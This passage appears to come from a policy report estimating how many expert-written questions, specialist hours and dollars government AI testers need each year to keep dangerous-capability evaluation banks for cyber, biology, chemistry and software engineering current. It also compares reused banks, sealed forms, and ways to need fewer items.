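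The last column of the table allows for items that share a protocol. A model that misunderstands a protocol will probably miss several questions about it, so five such questions provide less information than five unrelated ones. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, gives the standard correction from survey statistics. It divides the number of items by

1 + ρ(*m* − 1)

where *m* is the number of items per protocol and ρ is the correlation between their results. With five items per protocol and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 2.2, so 200 items are worth only 91 independent ones.

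The value of 0.3 is an assumption, but it seems reasonable given Miller's data. On three public tests with grouped questions, Miller found that allowing for the groups made the standard error 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05 times as large. For groups of those sizes, these ratios correspond to correlations of roughly 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5.

TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions on 52 protocols. If questions on the same protocol have a correlation of 0.3, the full set is worth about 98 independent questions. Each extra question on a protocol would add less than the last, and no number of questions on one protocol would be worth more than about 3.3 independent questions (1 ÷ 0.3). *GYROval* also cites a rule of thumb that the usual methods for grouped data need about 50 groups to be reliable, which TroubleshootingBench only just meets.

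Running the same questions repeatedly is much cheaper than writing new ones, but it can only partly replace them. Miller considers a test whose questions range evenly from ones the model never solves to ones it always solves. With 200 such questions, collecting five answers to each instead of one reduces the standard error from 3.5 points to 2.4. Collecting more answers can't reduce it below 2.0, because repeats average out the randomness in the model's answers but not the randomness in which questions the specialists happened to write. If a model gives the same answer every time, repeats don't reduce the error at all. An analyst who treated the 1,000 answers as answers to 1,000 separate questions would report a standard error of 1.6 points, which is too small.

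### Counting developers, releases and testers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) names five companies that had published and updated fuller safety frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The count is higher under a wider definition of a frontier developer. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve developers' frameworks, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* also counts twelve.

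The figure of four major releases a year per developer is an assumption, because no source gives a count. Five developers would then make 20 releases a year. OpenAI may well make more than four, since it released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra between April and September 2026 alone.

Government testing has been somewhat slower than 20 models a year. The UK AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models after about two years of work, or at least 15 a year, according to its director in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). In the United States, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. One model can have several evaluations, so that total may cover fewer than 40 models.

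The estimates cover four risk domains in which Beaumont reports rapid progress: cyber, biology, chemistry and software engineering. Software engineering is the least obvious choice, but a model that can do the work of AI engineers could speed up the development of more dangerous models.

The number of independent testers is harder to estimate. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) say in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that ten other countries have set up bodies similar to the British institute, making 11 in all. Few of them are likely to test every frontier model before release. The British institute has no legal power to demand access, and Kelly (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, that it might not get new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Private testers such as SecureBio and Irregular add to the total.

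| Input | Value used | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Leading developers | 5 | Future of Life Institute |
| Major releases per developer | 4 a year | Assumption |
| Risk domains | 4 | Beaumont |
| Items per form | 200 | Sample-size calculation, assuming independent items |
| Forms per domain in a reused bank | 2 | Assumption |
| Share of items lost to leaks each year, *e* | 25% | Assumption |
| Share that models outgrow each year, *s* | 50% | Where the earlier ranges for biology and cyber meet |
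| Share found faulty each year, *q* | 5% | Assumption, for a bank that specialists have already audited |

### A bank that testers reuse

In the cheaper policy, testers share one bank, use its items again and again, and replace those that stop working. With two forms of 200 items in each of four domains, the bank holds 1,600 items. If *N* is the size of the bank, the number of new items needed each year is

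*N* × [1 − (1 − *e*)(1 − *s*)(1 − *q*)]

The product inside the brackets is the share of items that survive all three kinds of loss, here 0.75 × 0.50 × 0.95, or about 36%. The custodian therefore has to replace 64% of the bank, which is 1,030 items. Adding the three loss rates would overstate the loss at 80%, because it counts an item twice if it leaks and also becomes too easy.

The formula assumes that the three losses are unrelated. If leaks and faults affected only items that had already become too easy for models, the custodian would need just 800 replacements.

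The result is an average over good and bad years. A burglar or hacker who reaches a question bank will probably copy all of it, so a 25% annual loss to leaks could mean one complete loss every four years. The custodian would need 840 new questions in a year without a leak and 1,600 in a year with a total leak. Sudden improvements in AI have a similar effect. If the share of questions that models outgrow jumps from 5% to 90%, the need rises from about 520 to almost 1,500. A custodian that hires enough specialists for an average year will be short of questions in the years when models change most.

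### Sealed forms for every release

In the stricter policy, each developer gets unseen items at every major release. The annual need is then

5 developers × 4 releases × 4 domains × 200 items = 16,000 items

If 5% of the questions proved faulty, the custodian would have to write about 16,800 to end up with about 16,000 usable ones. With twelve developers, the custodian would need 38,400 questions.

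Under the exposure budget, several developers can take the same form within a fixed period, such as three months. If each of the five developers released one model per quarter, the custodian would need only four forms a year in each domain, or 3,200 items in all. A developer with two releases in one quarter would need an extra form.

### Drafts, hours and dollars

The earlier estimates put the cost of an accepted item at $700 in the low case and $11,950 in the high case. Each accepted item takes eight hours of specialists' time in the low case and 73 in the high case, including time spent on rejected drafts and the expert baseline. These figures are for biosecurity questions, but the table uses them for all four domains.

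| Policy | New items a year | Drafts | Expert hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reused bank | 1,030 | 2,060 to 5,150 | 8,200 to 75,000 | $0.7 million to $12.3 million |
| Sealed forms, shared for a quarter | 3,200 | 6,400 to 16,000 | 26,000 to 234,000 | $2.2 million to $38 million |
| Separate sealed forms | 16,000 | 32,000 to 80,000 | 128,000 to 1.2 million | $11 million to $191 million |

Building the initial bank of 1,600 items would cost another $1.1 million to $19 million. The figures for the larger policies are probably a little too high, since vetting and secure handling should cost less per item as the bank grows.

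The supply of specialists may be a tighter limit than money. A specialist who works ten hours a week for 48 weeks provides 480 hours a year. At that rate, the reused bank would need between 17 and 157 specialists, and separate sealed forms would need between 267 and more than 2,400. By comparison, 57 virologists helped build the first Virology Capabilities Test. Separate sealed forms would best protect the questions from developers, but would also expose them to the most specialists.

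The US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) needs about 300 new questions a year. Even the reused bank would need more than three times as many. Separate sealed forms would use up more questions each year than the roughly 15,000 in the entire bank for Israel's university entrance exam.

For a government, the reused bank looks affordable. DSIT, the British ministry for science and technology, has set aside £240 million for the AI Security Institute in a four-year research budget starting in 2026, according to its annual report. That averages £60 million a year, or about $78 million at an assumed rate of $1.30 to the pound. The reused bank would cost between 1% and 16% of that yearly average. Separate sealed forms would cost at least 14% of it and, in the high case, more than twice the full amount.

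### What does it cost to run the tests?

Running a test of written questions costs far less than writing the questions. If 20 releases a year each answered 200 items in each of four domains five times, they would produce 80,000 answers. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) lists output from Claude Opus 4.1, an expensive model, at $75 per million tokens. At 1,000 tokens per answer, the year's testing would cost $6,000. Even if the models reasoned at length and used 20,000 tokens per answer, it would cost $120,000, about a sixth of the lowest estimate for restocking the reused bank.

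Agent tasks can reverse this. Hugging Face reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or less than $2 each. A full evaluation on PaperBench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of 20 research papers, costs about $9,500, or $475 per paper. If 200 items in one domain were agent tasks and each of the 20 releases attempted them once, the runs would cost about $7,400 at the leaderboard's average cost per run and $1.9 million at PaperBench's cost per paper.

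One attempt per task may not be enough. Hugging Face cites a customer-service test on which agents' success rate fell from 60% in a single run to 25% when they had to succeed in all eight. Eight attempts per task at the PaperBench rate would raise the annual cost to about $15 million, more than the high estimate for restocking the whole reused bank. This roughly matches the guess in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) that thorough evaluation of new capabilities might cost millions of dollars a year. The custodian should therefore spend more on checking long agent tasks before use, because a faulty task wastes money on computing every time a model attempts it.

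### Which assumptions matter most?

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at the values used above for the reused bank, which needs 1,030 new items a year.

| Input | Low value | New items a year | High value | New items a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found faulty | 2% | 1,010 | 20% | 1,120 |
| Lost to leaks | 5% | 880 | 50% | 1,220 |
| Outgrown | 10% | 570 | 100% | 1,600 |
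| Items per form | 100 | 515 | 427 | 2,200 |
| Separate banks | 1 | 1,030 | 11 | 11,330 |

The number of new items needed each year depends most on whether testers share a bank. If all 11 government institutes each kept a separate bank of 1,600 items, they would together need about 11,000 new items a year. The size of the forms has the second-largest effect. The high value of 427 is the number of items needed to keep the same precision with five items per protocol, so a custodian that saves money by writing several questions on each protocol may have to spend much of the savings on extra questions.

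The share of questions that are faulty has little effect on the number of replacements needed. Audits still matter because a wrong answer key distorts scores for as long as the question stays in the bank. An audit that finds no faults costs nearly as much as one that finds many.

Using different rates for different domains has a fairly small effect on the total. If 30% of the biology and chemistry items and 75% of the cyber and software items become too easy for models, the bank needs about 1,060 new items a year. Across the earlier ranges of rates, the total runs from 800 to 1,300.

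The cost per item affects the budget most, since the high case is 17 times the low one. A custodian could narrow that range cheaply by commissioning 50 items and recording the hours, rejected drafts and fees, which would improve the budget estimate more than any other single measurement.

### Ways to need fewer questions

A secure enclave would reduce the loss to leaks, but cutting that loss from 25% to 5% lowers the reused bank's need by only about 15%, to 880 items. An enclave would reduce the need for sealed forms much more, because the custodian could use each form for several developers and several releases. The need could then fall from 16,000 items to somewhere near that of the reused bank, though no custodian can yet count on this for the largest models.

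Sharing question banks saves the most, but a single leak or mistake in the answer keys would then damage every tester's results at once. The testers would also have to agree on a custodian they all trust, which may have become harder in the United States. The centre responsible for testing is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its staff report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Foreign institutes might hesitate to give it their best questions. As a compromise, testers could share harmless and dual-use questions, and each country could keep a small set of its own for checking surprising results.

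Adaptive selection reduced the number of items each model had to answer by up to 90% in work cited by *Knowing When to Stop* (2026). The custodian would still have to write the whole bank, so even if forms could shrink from 200 items to 20, the annual need would not fall from 16,000 to 1,600. *Knowing When to Stop* also notes that safety-critical tasks may not have a bank with known item difficulties. *Are We Testing Too Much?* adds that the selected items may no longer represent the full test. An official who needs to know about every step on a path to a weapon can't accept a test that skips some of them.

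Stopping a test early is more promising because it doesn't need difficulty estimates. The custodian divides a sealed form into four blocks of 50 items, opens one block, and opens the next only if the result is unclear. A model that scores 80% on the first block has a margin of error of about 11 points, so it is clearly above a threshold of 50%. If three-quarters of tests ended after one block and the rest needed all four, separate sealed forms would use 7,000 items a year instead of 16,000. The testers must set a stricter standard for each check, because applying the ordinary 5% rule four times raises the risk of a false result to about 13%. Each block must also cover the same mix of topics as the whole form.

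*Generated cyber tasks.* *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) compares a good security test to a consumer price index, whose basket of goods changes with what people buy. It suggests regularly building tasks from databases of newly reported vulnerabilities, so that nobody has to write each one by hand. If this worked for the whole cyber domain, separate sealed forms would need 4,000 fewer expert-written items a year. However, public explanations of a flaw soon become training data, so testers would have to use flaws reported after a model's training ended, and each task would be useful only briefly.

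Testing ten releases a year instead of 20 would halve the number of new items needed for separate sealed forms, to 8,000. It would hardly change the number needed for the reused bank, because the items become too easy as models improve, whether or not anyone tests those models. Testing fewer releases is sensible if testers skip minor updates to a model they have already examined, but not if developers stop submitting models, as Kelly reported might happen in Britain, because the untested models could be the most dangerous ones.

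### The case for a much smaller number

These estimates all assume that testers want a precise score for every developer in every domain. A decision about safeguards often requires much less, because testers need more questions only for models near a threshold.

*AusClinBench* (2026), a test of whether models follow Australian clinical policy, applies this idea. It has 142 items, of which 112 are secret. Before testing any model, *AusClinBench* set a threshold of 90% and a rule for the leading model's score. The model fails if the whole 95% confidence interval is below the threshold and passes if the whole interval is above it. More items are needed only if the interval includes 90%, which with 142 items means a score between about 85% and about 95%.

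Items that have become too easy for the best models can still be used to test weaker models against a fixed threshold. The bank then loses items only to leaks and faults, and needs 460 new items a year to stay at 1,600. If the result is undecided in only two of the four domains, the custodian can restock only those two, with 230 new items a year at a total cost of $0.2 million to $2.7 million.

Testers should also limit how many questions they use when a model is very close to a threshold. Showing that a true score of 52% is above 50% would take about 4,900 independent questions, which would cost at least $3.4 million for one domain. The threshold is a rough judgement about danger, so it hardly matters whether such a model is just above or just below it. The developer would do better to apply the stricter safeguards, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

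But 230 items a year won't always be enough, because thresholds don't stay fixed. Each new threshold, such as Anthropic's CB-2, needs items about different and usually harder work. Two forms of 200 items for one new threshold would raise that year's need from 230 to 630. The custodian also can't wait for an undecided result before hiring writers. If a set takes six months to write and developers release a new model every three, the tested model will have been superseded twice by the time the items are ready. Writing for the next threshold therefore has to begin while models are still well below it.
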